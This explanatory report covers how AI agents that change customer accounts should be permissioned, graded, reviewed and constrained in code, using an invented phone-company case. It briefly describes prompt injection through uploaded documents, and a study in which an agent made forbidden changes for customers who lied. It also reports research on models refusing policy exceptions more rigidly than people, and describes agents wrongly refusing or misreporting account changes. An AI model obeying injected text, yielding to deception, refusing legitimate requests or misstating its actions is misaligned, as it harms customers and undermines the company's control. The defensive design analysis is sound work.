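# AI agents that act on customer accounts: permissions, audit trails and the right to challenge

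## What happens when an AI agent acts on a customer's account

An AI agent is a program that takes in information, decides what to do next and does it, usually with a large language model (software that reads and writes text) at its core. Companies have begun to connect agents to the systems that hold customer accounts, so an agent can issue a refund where an older system would have explained how to apply for one. An account action is a change that an agent makes to a customer's account, rather than an answer in words. Examples include issuing a refund, waiving a fee, restarting service and changing an email address.

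An AI agent that acts on a customer's account may be a company's agent, which the company runs and authorises, or a customer's agent, which the customer authorises to deal with the company. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, a San Francisco mother says her agent got her $250 back by returning online purchases that she would once not have bothered to return. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* reports that another customer's agent, Grok Bot, can phone a business for a paying subscriber, make a request and send back a summary of the call. Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase have banned customers' agents from carrying out transactions.

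### From the message to the ledger

In an invented example, a phone company has cut off a customer's line over an unpaid bill and added a $15 late fee. She pays the bill, then writes in the company's website chat that she was in hospital when it fell due, and asks the company to waive the fee and restore her line. The company's policy lets its agent waive one late fee in twelve months if the customer had a good reason for paying late, and restore a line once the customer has paid the overdue bill.

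A customer's message arrives with a login, which determines the account that the agent may open. This can go wrong before the model reads the message, because someone else may have the customer's password, or the login may belong to a relative who shares the account but has no right to change it.

The model then gathers facts through other programs, its only view of the account. They return the balance, the payment history, the past year's waivers and the text of the policy. These lookups don't change the account, but they can mislead the model. If the payment system takes a few hours to post her payment, the record still shows a debt she no longer owes. If the account has two lines, hers and her son's, the model may pick the wrong one. It may also miss the relevant rule. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces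 competition and consumer law in the UK, describes a retail agent that does not always take a shop's extended returns policy into account when it decides on a refund. The phone company's agent would make the same mistake if it found the general rule that late fees stand but not the exception for good reasons.

Next the model proposes what to do by writing a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something. It might write `waive_fee(account, $15)`, for example, and then `restart(line)`. A tool call is only text, so nothing on the account has changed yet and stopping is easy. Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, describe three ways an agent goes wrong here: it changes the wrong record, changes too much or too little, or makes the right changes in the wrong order. Order matters because an early change can block a later one or undo its effect.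 If the agent restarts the line while the $15 still counts as overdue, the billing system may suspend the line again that night.

A program outside the model receives the tool call. In a careful design, it first runs a policy check, which is ordinary code that allows or blocks the call. The check might test whether $15 is within the agent's limit and whether this customer has already had a waiver this year. If the call passes, the program executes it. This step can fail in the same ways as other software. The check may still use last year's limit, or the connection may drop just after the waiver goes through, so that the agent tries again and credits the $15 twice.

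The billing record now shows a $15 credit, and the network's record shows an active line. These records are often in separate systems, so one change can succeed while the other fails, and the customer can receive the credit but still have no phone service. Other programs then use the updated records, regardless of who or what changed them, to prepare the next invoice and the list of accounts that go to debt collection.

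Finally, the agent writes to the customer. The model composes this message from scratch, so it can differ from the ledger. The agent may tell the customer that her line has been restored when it hasn't. Or it may wrongly refuse her request without mentioning that a person could review the case.

Most of these faults end in either a wrong grant, which gives a customer something the rules do not allow, such as a second waiver within the year, or a wrong refusal, which denies something they do allow. The rules include customers' legal rights as well as the company's own policy. In its guidance, the CMA tells businesses to prepare a refund agent for customers' statutory rights and the terms of their contracts. A single mistake can produce both errors. If an agent restarts the son's line, which the company had suspended for some other reason, it makes a wrong grant on that line and leaves the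 mother's request unmet on the other.

### Agents, chatbots and fixed rules

A chatbot could have handled the first part of this exchange by looking up the fee, explaining it and giving the conditions for a waiver. According to the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), chatbots mainly generate responses, while agents also decide what to do next and do it. Many chatbots can also access live data, but an agent uses that data to complete a task.

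A false entry in a customer's ledger can do harm without anyone relying on it, because billing, collections and the network all use the entry. If an agent only tells her something false about a late fee, the harm comes when she relies on it, and she may check first. Chen and colleagues call changes to a firm's records "backend writes" and note that an error in a refund, cancellation or booking is likewise more than a bad reply.

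Companies also automated account changes with fixed rules long before language models. A rule might waive a late fee if it is under $20 and the customer has had no waiver in twelve months. Such code treats identical accounts identically, and an engineer can predict what it will do by reading it. But it cannot interpret the customer's sentence about the hospital. A language model can judge whether a hospital stay is a good reason for paying late, notice that the customer has two lines, and ask which one she means.

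That flexibility means two customers with the same facts may get different outcomes because one explained herself better, and a customer with a persuasive story may get a waiver that a rule would have refused. The phone company in the example therefore uses both a model and a policy check. The model assesses the reason for the late payment, because no rule can list every possible reason, and the policy check counts the waivers, which takes no judgement.

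The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, sorts such systems by how much they do unprompted. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) sets out five levels:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Tool | Responds to a single request, with no outside action |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps and proposes them; the user carries them out |
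| Operator | Completes a bounded task from start to finish once authorised |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work itself; a person approves high-impact decisions |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions and manages resources with little human help |

The phone company's agent is an operator. It completes a narrow job without a person and reports back. In March 2026, the DRCF regarded the top two levels as still mostly theoretical.

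### How many companies had let agents act by late 2026

AI that talks to customers was common by then. It is much harder to establish how common it was for AI to change their accounts, because companies and regulators mostly publish figures on other things.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations, 352 of them financial firms, for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Among the financial firms, 52% had taken up agentic AI (29% as a pilot and 23% at a more mature stage), and 74% had AI customer support at the pilot stage or beyond. Both categories are broader than agents that can change an account, because agentic AI includes systems that only move internal paperwork and customer support includes chatbots that only answer questions. The sample also leans towards early adopters. Fintechs (young technology-based firms) made up more than half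 of the financial firms, and 57% of them had taken up agentic AI, compared with 45% of traditional institutions.

The UK regulators describe how businesses use agents but don't give a count. In March 2026 the CMA reported that businesses already used agents to process refunds and handle service requests, but that these agents had limited roles, had little authority towards consumers and often handed over to staff. The DRCF placed most working systems at the assistant or operator level. One of its examples is close to an account action. The insurer Allianz has launched seven agents that gather evidence and together process a single claim for spoiled food.

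Companies tend to report the share of enquiries that never reached a person. Airbnb said its AI assistant settled about 40% of customer-service issues without staff in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Airbnb三季度营收49亿美元同比增19%，新增120亿美元回购授权* (2026). Analysts at Raymond James put the share at 33% in the previous quarter, according to Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026). The share grew quickly, but it can include issues that ended with an explanation as well as those that ended with a refund. Airbnb plans to launch an AI travel agent in the first half of 2027 that would help with payment problems, reimbursement and rescheduling, according to Mint's *Airbnb to launch AI travel agent in 2027* (2026).

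Phone companies were the nearest match to the invented case, and they were moving carefully. In July 2026, T-Mobile in the Czech Republic opened a voice agent to customers that explains bills, handles basic roaming requests and leaves harder cases to staff, according to Channeltrends' *T-Mobile nasazuje AI hlasového asistenta. Pomůže s vyúčtováním i roamingem*. The AI chief of its parent group, Deutsche Telekom, told Dina (2026) in *'It's goosebumps': Deutsche Telekom on real-time call translation* that agents were replacing the group's phone menus and that the share of calls handled without a human rose every month. In Britain, Virgin Media O2 announced a voice agent for broadband faults. Staff will monitor every call, and customers can still ask for a person, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (19-25 Sept 2026)* (2026).

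At some firms, an employee decides what to do and the AI agent carries it out. At L'Oréal, an adviser who decides to give a customer a discount code now types a prompt and the software issues it, instead of the adviser clicking through about 15 screens in ten minutes, according to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026).

Companies can buy agents that go further. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported in December that Amazon's cloud business had added refund-processing agents to its customer-service product, though this doesn't show how many companies had bought it. On this evidence, companies were using agents to carry out narrow tasks such as refunds. In late 2026, a customer who phoned was probably still more likely to reach an agent that could explain a $15 fee than one that could waive it.

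### Fast actions and quiet refusals

The customer has good reason to want the agent to act. She has no phone, so her employer, her doctor and her son cannot reach her while she waits in a queue for a human adviser. An agent could restore the line in seconds.

The same speed means an account action may take effect before anyone can object. That matters little in her case, since the company can put $15 back on the bill, but it matters a great deal if a thief asked to change the email address on the account. The DRCF warns that people may struggle to follow what an agent has done when it takes several steps almost at once. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that contestability becomes more important as automated execution gets faster. Contestability is a customer's practical ability to learn of a decision, dispute it before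 someone who can change it, and have it put right. Mateescu is writing about people who hand tasks to their own agent and can narrow its powers or switch it off. The phone customer can do neither with the company's agent, so she depends even more on being able to object afterwards.

Adding checks to every request would be a poor answer. Chen and colleagues point out that extra checks take computing time and burden customers with needless confirmations, while too few let avoidable errors through. They built a system that keeps simple requests on a fast path and moves a request to a slower one, with a check before each change, when instructions, records and policy conflict. In simulated retail service, reliability on those conflicted requests improved in all three configurations they tried, although results across all requests were mixed. Most of the conflicts that triggered the slower path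 came up after the customer's first message. The phone customer's request also looks routine until a lookup shows that she had a waiver four months ago.

An agent can wrongly refuse a request as quickly as it can wrongly grant one, but wrong refusals are much easier to miss. If 10,000 customers ask the phone company to waive a $15 fee, 6,000 of them qualify, and the agent wrongly decides 2% of the requests in each group, it makes 80 wrong grants, which cost the company $1,200, and 120 wrong refusals, which cost customers $1,800. An auditor can find the wrong grants by checking the 5,960 waivers in the ledger, but the wrong refusals don't appear there because a refusal doesn't change the ledger. The company will discover them only if it also samples its refusals or customers complain, and customers who don't know the policy have no reason to complain. If the company measures its agent by the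 share of requests that never reach a person, it also counts each wrongly refused customer who gives up as a success.

A pause before every account action would give the company time to catch some of the 80 wrong grants. It would not help the 120 customers who were refused, because a refusal takes effect without any account action. Any of them who needed the waiver to restart their line would have no service in the meantime.

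## Grading account actions and setting the agent's limits

A company that lets an agent change accounts has to decide which changes the agent may make without further approval, up to what amount and how often. A rule that sets this is called an authority limit. The phone company already has one, which lets its agent waive one late fee per customer in twelve months. To set the others, it needs a list of everything the agent could do to an account.

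Patel, in *When AI Agents Can Act, Permission Rules Are the New Guardrails*, an opinion article for customer-service managers, advises companies to start from the commitments to customers that the agent could create, change or reverse, rather than the systems it will connect to. A list of systems would have one entry for the phone company's billing system, but that connection might let the agent waive a fee, refund a payment, move a due date and change the bank account that pays the bill. A single tool can also cover unrelated actions. `update_account(field, value)` can change a customer's preferred language or the email address that receives her password resets, so each field needs its own entry. The risk of an action also depends on the circumstances, since restarting a phone line is less risky after the customer has paid than while she still owes $200.

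Last year's records of what human advisers did are a good check on the list, because they include requests that a designer might not think of, such as moving a dead man's number to his widow's account.

### What to grade

The company should first consider the size of the possible loss, which the sum in the tool call can be a poor guide to. A wrong $15 waiver costs $15, but a customer can lose her whole account through a wrong change of email address, even though the change itself costs nothing. The company should also note who bears the loss. It can absorb small losses across thousands of accounts, while a customer whom the agent moves to the wrong plan may pay an extra $20 every month until she notices.

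Whether an action can be reversed depends on how much time has passed as well as on the kind of action. The company can reverse a mistaken credit on the next bill. Money that has reached a customer's bank card is harder to recover, and once the company gives a closed line's number to someone else, the previous owner has lost it. The grade should therefore allow for a realistic delay before anyone notices the mistake.

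Actions that change who controls an account need particular care, even when they involve no money, because whoever gains control can then request everything else. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes an AI-assisted tool that helped people who had lost access to their Instagram accounts. The tool could email them a password reset link, but the system failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. A stranger could therefore get a link for someone else's account and log in, unless the owner had switched on a second login step. Meta blames a bug in separate code and maintains that the AI tool itself worked as intended. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, a breach date of 17 April and discovery on 31 May, more than six weeks later. Meta calls its own count for Nebraska an upper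 bound, since some of the logins may have been the owners'.

Urgency is a reason to let the agent act. If a thief has a customer's phone, he can run up charges while her report waits in a queue. But thieves posing as customers also claim to be in a hurry. Urgency should matter most when the company can easily undo the action, and matter little when the action would give someone new control of the account.

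*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) offers a longer set of criteria. The paper, by three Google DeepMind researchers, describes how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another, and it lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it. These include reversibility and criticality, which means how important the task is and how much harm a failure would do. Two others are verifiability, meaning how easily someone can check the result, and subjectivity, meaning how far success depends on preference rather than fact.

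Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task until someone can verify each piece. The phone company already does part of this for the $15 waiver, since its policy check counts past waivers and the model judges only the customer's reason. That judgement is still hard to verify, because two fair-minded advisers could disagree about it. The company could require a hospital letter, but it would then be collecting medical records to decide on a $15 waiver.

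For routine tasks that do little harm and are easy to undo, Tomašev and colleagues would give a trusted agent a standing permission. For high-stakes tasks, they would grant permission case by case, only for as long as the task lasts and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. If a task fails halfway, software may automatically reassign it if it is reversible, but a critical and irreversible task should stop or go to a person. If the billing system rejects a waiver, the phone company's agent can try again. If a change of email address fails after the system has deleted the old address, the agent should stop and call a person. The framework is an untested proposal, mainly about networks of agents that hire one another. Its eleven characteristics don't include who bears the loss or who controls the account, so a company that uses it for customer accounts should add both.

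### Grading refusals separately

A request can be low-risk to grant but high-risk to refuse. If the agent wrongly restores a suspended phone line, the company gives away a few days of service and can suspend the line again. If the agent wrongly refuses, the customer has no phone and may miss a call from her doctor, which the company can't undo.

Grading schemes tend to cover the risk of granting requests but not of refusing them. In *The AI Permission Map Every CX Leader Needs Before Scaling Support*, Patel grades six kinds of support work, from answering questions about policy (low to moderate risk) to resetting accounts and changing login details (critical). Refusing a request isn't among them. An agent that can't give refunds therefore looks safe under such a scheme, although it can wrongly turn away many customers.

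The company can grade a refusal by asking the same questions from the customer's side: what she loses if the refusal is wrong, whether approving the request later would undo the harm, and how long she can wait. Refusing a plan change usually leaves her situation unchanged, but refusing to act on a report of a stolen phone lets the thief keep using her line.

### A scale from reading to acting

Once each action has a grade, the company can assign it a degree of freedom. Patel's scale has six modes, shown here with examples from the phone account:

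| Mode | What the agent may do | On the phone account |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | View approved information | Look up the balance |
| Recommend-only | Suggest a next step | Tell an adviser that the customer qualifies for a waiver |
| Draft-only | Prepare something without sending or executing it | Write the adviser's reply |
| Execute-limited | Complete low-risk actions | Restart a line after payment |
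| Execute-gated | Act after approval or verification | Refund $400 once an adviser agrees |
| Escalate | Stop and pass the case to a person | Hand over a dispute about the debt |

One agent can work in several modes because the mode is set for each action. The mode can even depend on whether the agent would grant or refuse a request. For example, the agent might restart a line on its own but escalate the request whenever it would refuse.

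The scale is less helpful about amounts. Patel puts all discounts and refunds in the execute-gated mode, and the permission map rates all refunds as high-risk. A company that followed this literally would have an adviser approve every $15 waiver, which could cost more than the mistakes it prevents. The execute-gated mode also combines two safeguards. A code sent to the customer's phone helps verify who is asking, but only approval by someone who knows the policy addresses whether the company owes her the money.

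### When a UK customer's request becomes an automated decision

The choice of mode can also have legal consequences. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, expects a company to choose an agent's degree of autonomy deliberately and to set permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to what the agent could do with personal data. It also suggests that companies register an owner for each agent. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, as the ICO (2026) had announced, but still uses the old initials.

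Special rules apply when software alone decides something important about a person. The draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (UK GDPR is the country's main data protection law, and ADM is automated decision-making) sets three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The system makes a decision about a person.
- The decision is significant, meaning that it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one.
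- The decision is solely automated, meaning that no person has meaningful involvement in it. A person who approves whatever the screen shows would not count.

The draft defines a decision as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what happens next or engage someone's rights. Applying a rule that a person has already set may not count as a decision. The ICO gives the example of a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. Its software then accepts or rejects each card, but the business made the decision. By contrast, a lettings platform makes a decision through its software when that software evaluates a would-be tenant by analysing their letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, and then allows or blocks the lease.

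Suppose a customer of the phone company in the UK pays her overdue bill, and code restores her line because the balance is zero. This resembles the payment card example, so the restart probably isn't a decision by the system. It probably would be one if a model first used her payment history to estimate whether she is likely to fall behind again.

The late-fee waiver is probably a decision too, because the model assesses whether her hospital stay was a good enough reason. Replacing "good reason" with a fixed list, such as illness, bereavement or a bank error, may not change that if a model still has to interpret her message to decide whether she fits the list. For most customers, $15 won't be significant, but the company shouldn't rely on the amount alone. The draft lists issuing a penalty, fine or charge among enforcement actions with a legal effect, and a lawyer might argue about whether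 a private company's late fee belongs there. The fee is also more likely to be significant if the company keeps the line off until she pays, because the ICO considers access to essential private services when judging significance, and a phone line is a plausible example.

An account closure can fall on either side of the test. If the company closes the account because the customer asked it to, the decision was hers. If the agent closes it because her calls look like fraud, the case resembles the ICO's example of an automated freeze on a bank account after signs of fraud. The ICO says such a freeze can be significant because it affects the person's finances and may have knock-on effects elsewhere. Closing a phone line can also have knock-on effects, for instance if her bank sends login codes to that number.

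The same decision may matter greatly to one customer and hardly at all to another. If a company can't confidently tell these customers apart, the ICO advises it to give all of them the legal safeguards, including a way to contest the outcome. A billing record won't show which customers rely on their phone to call a carer, so the phone company would do best to treat every refusal that leaves a line off as significant.

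Her reason for paying late, a hospital stay, is health information, which the law protects more strictly as special category data. Under the draft, a company may base a significant, solely automated decision even partly on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under narrow conditions that involve a substantial public interest. An agent that weighs her hospital stay when deciding whether to restore her phone line could breach this rule. The simplest remedy is to restore the line as soon as she pays the overdue bill and decide about the fee separately. The agent's judgement about the hospital stay would then affect only the $15 fee.

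All this rests on draft guidance on automated decisions, which the ICO (2026) put out for consultation from 31 March to 29 May. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists that guidance as forthcoming. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, expects separate guidance on AI agents in spring 2027. A company that sets its limits before then should record which ones depend on the distinction between a rule and a judgement, since the final wording could change that distinction.

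### A money limit for acting alone

Grades and legal tests don't tell a company whether its agent should refund $20 or $2,000 without asking. For that, it can compare what a review costs with what it saves. The calculation needs five quantities:

- *e* is the share of cases that the agent gets wrong when it acts alone.
- *h* is the share that are wrong when a human reviewer decides.
- *L* is the loss from one wrong decision.
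- *r* is the share of that loss that the company can recover.
- *c* is the cost of one review, including the cost of the delay.

If the agent acts alone, errors cost an average of *e*(1 − *r*)*L* per case. If a person reviews every case, errors cost *h*(1 − *r*)*L*, and the review adds *c*. Acting alone is cheaper when

*e*(1 − *r*)*L* < *h*(1 − *r*)*L* + *c*,

which simplifies to

(*e* − *h*)(1 − *r*)*L* < *c*.

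The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. Dividing both sides by (*e* − *h*)(1 − *r*) gives the largest loss at which the agent should still act alone: *c* / ((*e* − *h*)(1 − *r*)).

In an invented example, the agent is wrong in 5% of refund cases and a reviewer in 2%. A review costs $8, with $5 for staff time and $3 for the customer's wait. If the company can recover nothing, the limit is $8 divided by the 0.03 difference in error rates, or about $267. If it can recover half, the limit doubles to about $533. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar point, without a calculation, that the overhead of careful delegation can exceed the value of a short, predictable task with little at stake.

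The result moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Invented inputs | Limit |
|---|---|
| Agent 5% wrong, reviewer 2%, review $8, nothing recoverable | $267 |
| Same, but half the loss is recoverable | $533 |
| Same as the first row, but the agent is 10% wrong | $100 |
| Same as the first row, but the reviewer is 4% wrong | $800 |
| Same as the first row, but the customer waits overnight, so review costs $23 | $767 |

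A company should estimate the recoverable share conservatively, counting only the money it would actually get back, minus the cost of recovering it. It could in theory reverse a mistaken $15 credit, but few companies would bill a customer for it after telling her that the fee was gone.

The reviewer's error rate also depends on how the review works. An error rate of 2% makes sense if the reviewer looks at the case afresh. If the reviewer sees only the agent's proposed grants, and the two make mistakes independently, a wrong grant slips through in just 0.1% of cases (5% of 2%). Review then prevents more losses, so the limit drops to about $163. But the two may well make the same mistakes. If the payment system is hours behind, for example, both see the same false debt. If that leaves 4% of cases wrong even after review, the limit rises to $800. The limit is higher because the company is paying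 for reviews that catch little, not because $800 refunds are safe. The company would do better to fix the payment record.

An average error rate can also mislead because dishonest requests for $260 become more common once people learn that the agent refunds up to $267 without a check. The company should therefore use the error rate for requests near the limit, which may be much higher than the average. With an error rate of 10%, the limit would be $100.

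The calculation works badly for changes to an email address or login, where an attacker chooses the timing and the loss has no clear upper limit. It also compares only two options, an agent alone and an agent with a reviewer. If both would often be fooled, the company needs a third option, such as a separate identity check.

### Whose loss the limit counts

So far *L* has counted only the company's loss, because the example was a wrong refund. If the same were done for refusals, wrongly refusing a $15 waiver would count as a $15 gain, and the agent would be allowed to refuse everything by itself. *L* therefore has to include what the customer loses.

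Suppose a customer loses $40 a day in missed shifts while her line is off, and a complaint takes ten days to settle. A wrong refusal then costs her $400, and a credit for ten days of phone service would hardly reduce that loss. At the same error rates, a review before a refusal prevents an average loss of $12. A customer who would otherwise be refused loses little by waiting, so most of the $3 for delay disappears and the review costs about $5, less than a review before a grant. A person should therefore review the case before the agent refuses. If the agent would restart the line, a mistake costs the company perhaps $10 of service and a review would save an average of 30 cents, so the agent should go ahead without one.

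If a review costs $5, the agent may refuse a request without one when the customer stands to lose less than about $167. It may therefore refuse a $15 waiver to a customer whose phone works, but not to one who would lose her line without it.

A company that leaves out the customer's loss treats it as zero. Even if it can't know what each customer would lose, it can set a few values, for example $15 for a fee and $400 for a line that stays off, and adjust them when complaints show what people actually lost.

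### Caps on totals

A limit on each action doesn't cap how much the company can lose overnight. Suppose a software update makes every customer's record show no earlier waivers, and someone posts on a forum that the chat will waive anyone's late fee. By morning the agent has wrongly waived 4,000 fees of $15 each, all far below the $267 limit, and the company has lost $60,000.

The limit formula is based on the average case and doesn't account for faults that affect every case. If errors were random, 4,000 waivers at a 5% error rate would include about 200 wrong ones, worth $3,000, but a fault of this kind can make all 4,000 wrong at once. A human adviser who misread the policy would do far less damage in one shift.

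The phone company therefore needs caps on totals as well. A cap per customer stops someone from splitting an $800 refund into four requests for $200. It should cover all credits together, so that a customer can't collect a waiver, an outage credit and a goodwill refund for the same complaint. A cap across all customers limits the number and total cost of waivers the agent can grant in an hour or a night. If the busiest normal night brings 300 waivers, a cap of 600 leaves room for a surge and limits the cost to $9,000 a night. The policy check has to keep these counts, because the model has access only to the current conversation.

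When the agent reaches a cap, it should pass further requests to people. Those customers may well qualify, so the agent should not tell them that they don't. After a network failure, the company may owe thousands of people a credit on the same day, so a named manager must be able to raise the cap quickly. Refusals need a limit too. If the agent normally refuses 40 waivers a night and suddenly refuses 400, the company should stop it from refusing alone until someone finds out why.

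Dollar caps don't limit actions that are free, such as sending a reset link. The Instagram breach averaged about 460 affected people a day over the 44 days between the two dates in the Maine filing. A cap on all resets might have missed these among genuine requests. The number of links sent to addresses that weren't on the account would have been a much better sign of the breach, and the right cap for those links is zero.

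Low caps also suit a new agent. Tomašev and colleagues would start an agent that has little track record with transaction caps and mandatory oversight, then loosen both as it earns trust. They also warn that an agent can build a good reputation by taking only simple, low-risk tasks, so six months of correct $15 waivers are weak evidence that the phone company's agent can handle $250 refunds.

### Exceptions to the policy

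Limits determine what the agent may do under the policy, but some customers will have a good case for something the policy forbids. Suppose the phone customer had a waiver four months ago and has now been in hospital again. The policy allows one waiver in twelve months, so refusing her isn't strictly a wrong refusal, but a human adviser might still waive the fee.

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) found that language models were much less likely than people to make exceptions to a policy. In the study, 303 people in the US and 13 models responded to the same ten scenarios, each with a policy and a request that broke it. The breach had six levels of severity, and each person saw one level of each scenario. In one scenario, a shop accepts returns only if the shirt is in its original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. In this case,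 72.7% of the people would process the return, but the models usually refused.

People also took account of how serious the breach was. When an address lay 15 miles outside a delivery area, 90.6% refused to deliver, but when it was 0.01 miles outside, 59.6% agreed. The models refused at nearly the same rate whether the breach was large or small. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and severity, and less often than Google's Gemini models, the most flexible group, in 48.

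Instructions did little to change this. When DiSorbo and colleagues told models to reason from an ethical theory, the models mostly found ethical grounds for following the policy. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step narrowed the average gap between its refusal rate and people's only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Further training on human answers worked better. Training GPT-4o on 50 people's answers and explanations for each scenario cut its gap from 42.6 points to 15.9, while training on yes-or-no answers alone cut it to 29.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, came slightly closer to people after training on yes-or-no answers (16.2 points) than on full explanations (21.9). Models trained on one scenario also moved closer to people in others, which suggests they had learned more than the answer to a single question.

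These results show a tendency to test for, but not how an agent in late 2026 would behave, because the models date from 2024 and 2025. The participants weren't customer-service staff, and they answered a single question with no customer to argue back. Agreement with most people is also a doubtful standard for what a company should allow. In another scenario, 79.1% approved welfare benefits for a family that earned one dollar too much, which might be kind but unlawful if an official did it. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. In the torn-shirt scenario, however, following the policy might be unlawful, because a shop that delivers damaged goods often owes the customer a remedy by law. The shop should correct its policy instead of hoping that the agent will overlook it.

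No policy foresees everything, so letting an agent make exceptions can help customers with unusual problems that the rules weren't written for. But an agent's exceptions are hard to keep rare. A human adviser who waives a fee out of sympathy does so for one customer, while a story that persuades an agent may work for everyone who copies it.

The phone company can avoid both problems by letting the agent recognise a possible exception but not rule on it. The agent passes the case to a person with a note of the customer's reason, and if reviewers keep accepting the same reason, the company adds it to the policy. A review can be worth its cost even for $15, because the error rate is different in these cases. If 70% of the agent's refusals in such cases were wrong by the company's own standards, a review would save the customer about $10 on average and cost the company $5.

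A small goodwill budget would reduce the number of reviews. The company might let the agent give each customer one extra $15 credit every three years, up to $2,000 a month in total. The agent would then have some room for judgement, and the company would know the maximum cost.

### Limits for ten actions on the phone account

The table below applies the grades, the invented error rates and the caps to the phone company. It rounds the refund limit down from $267 to $250 and the limit for refusing alone from $167 to $150. "Alone" means within the caps on totals. A replacement SIM, the chip or code that links a phone to its number, gets one of the strictest limits because whoever holds it receives the customer's calls and texts, including any login codes from her bank. Suspending a phone reported stolen gets a loose limit because a false report leaves the owner without service for some hours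 and the company can restore the line.

| Action | Main loss if wrongly done, and who bears it | Can the company undo it? | Changes control? | Urgent? | Agent may grant | Agent may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waive first $15 late fee in twelve months | $15, company | Yes, on the next bill | No | Only if the line is off | Alone | Alone if the line works; otherwise a person decides |
| Waive a second late fee in twelve months | $15, company | Yes, on the next bill | No | Only if the line is off | From the goodwill budget; otherwise a person decides | A person decides |
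| Restart a line after payment | A few days' service, company | Yes | No | Yes | Alone | A person decides |
| Refund a duplicate payment | The refund, company | Partly | No | Sometimes | Alone up to $250; above that, after approval | Alone up to $150; above that, a person decides |
| Change the monthly plan | Higher bills until she notices, customer | Mostly | No | No | Alone, once she confirms the price | Alone, with the reason |
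| Suspend a phone reported stolen | Hours without service, customer | Mostly | No | Very | Alone | A person decides at once |
| Change the email address or reset the login | The account, customer | Often too late | Yes | Sometimes | After a separate identity check; a person decides if she can't use the old address | A person decides |
| Issue a replacement SIM | The number and accounts tied to it, customer | Often too late | Yes | Often | After a separate identity check and a person's approval | A person decides |
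| Close the account at her request | Her phone number, customer | Only until the number goes to someone else | Ends it | Rarely | After a person confirms it with her | A person decides |
| Close the account over suspected fraud | Service and number, customer | Only until the number goes to someone else | Ends it | Sometimes | Recommend only; a person decides | No customer request to refuse |

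## Enforcing the limits outside the model

The phone company could put a limit such as "never refund more than $250 without approval" in the agent's prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads at the start of each conversation. The model would usually comply, but its output also depends on everything the customer types and everything other programs return. If it writes `refund(account, $400)` anyway, the prompt can't block the refund.

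In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material the model will read, such as a letter a customer uploads, to pull the model away from its own instructions. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that instructions in a prompt can't reliably prevent this once an agent has powerful tools.

Customers can sometimes get an agent to make a forbidden change just by lying. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 as a customer-service agent on τ²-bench, a set of simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks with written policies. Without an outside safeguard, the agent made a forbidden change in 20% of attempts by simulated airline customers who lied about their eligibility. Newer models may resist better, but customers can try again. If a lie works 2% of the time, someone who tries it in 100 separate chats has an 87% chance of at least one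 success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, if the attempts are independent).

A real limit is therefore code that runs regardless of what the model writes. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of work from 2024 to 2026, Zhou and Zhang (2026) sort such mechanisms into four groups: those that turn a policy into precise rules, tie authority to an identity, check each action, or control where data may go. The phone company needs mechanisms from all four groups.

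### The agent's own identity

A company can enforce an agent's limits only if its systems can identify which requests come from the agent. The easiest way to connect an agent is to let it reuse the customer's login session or an adviser's staff account, but the billing system then treats the agent's requests as that person's. Under this arrangement, called impersonation, the company can't give the agent tighter limits than the person has, or block the agent without also blocking the person.

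Under delegation, the agent acts under its own identity on behalf of a named person, so both are visible. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, provides a format for this. It builds on OAuth, a widely used system in which a login service issues a token, a short piece of data that a program presents with each request. The service usually signs the token, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. The phone company's token might contain:

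```
{
  "iss": "phone-company-login",
  "aud": "account-tools",
  "sub": "customer-48213",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent-7" },
  "account": "A-1093",
  "scope": "waive_fee restart_line",
  "iat": 1793534400,
  "exp": 1793534700
}
```

The `sub` (subject) entry identifies the customer, and the `act` (actor) entry identifies the agent working for her. Without the `act` entry, the request would appear to come from the customer herself. Other entries show which service issued the token, which program may accept it, which account it covers and which two actions it permits. The last two entries are times in seconds, 300 apart, so the token expires after five minutes.

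If the agent passes the job to a second agent, RFC 8693 puts the second agent in the outer `act` entry and the first one inside it. The inner entry is only informational and plays no part in the decision to allow a request. Ibrahim and Li want that decision to take the whole chain of agents into account.

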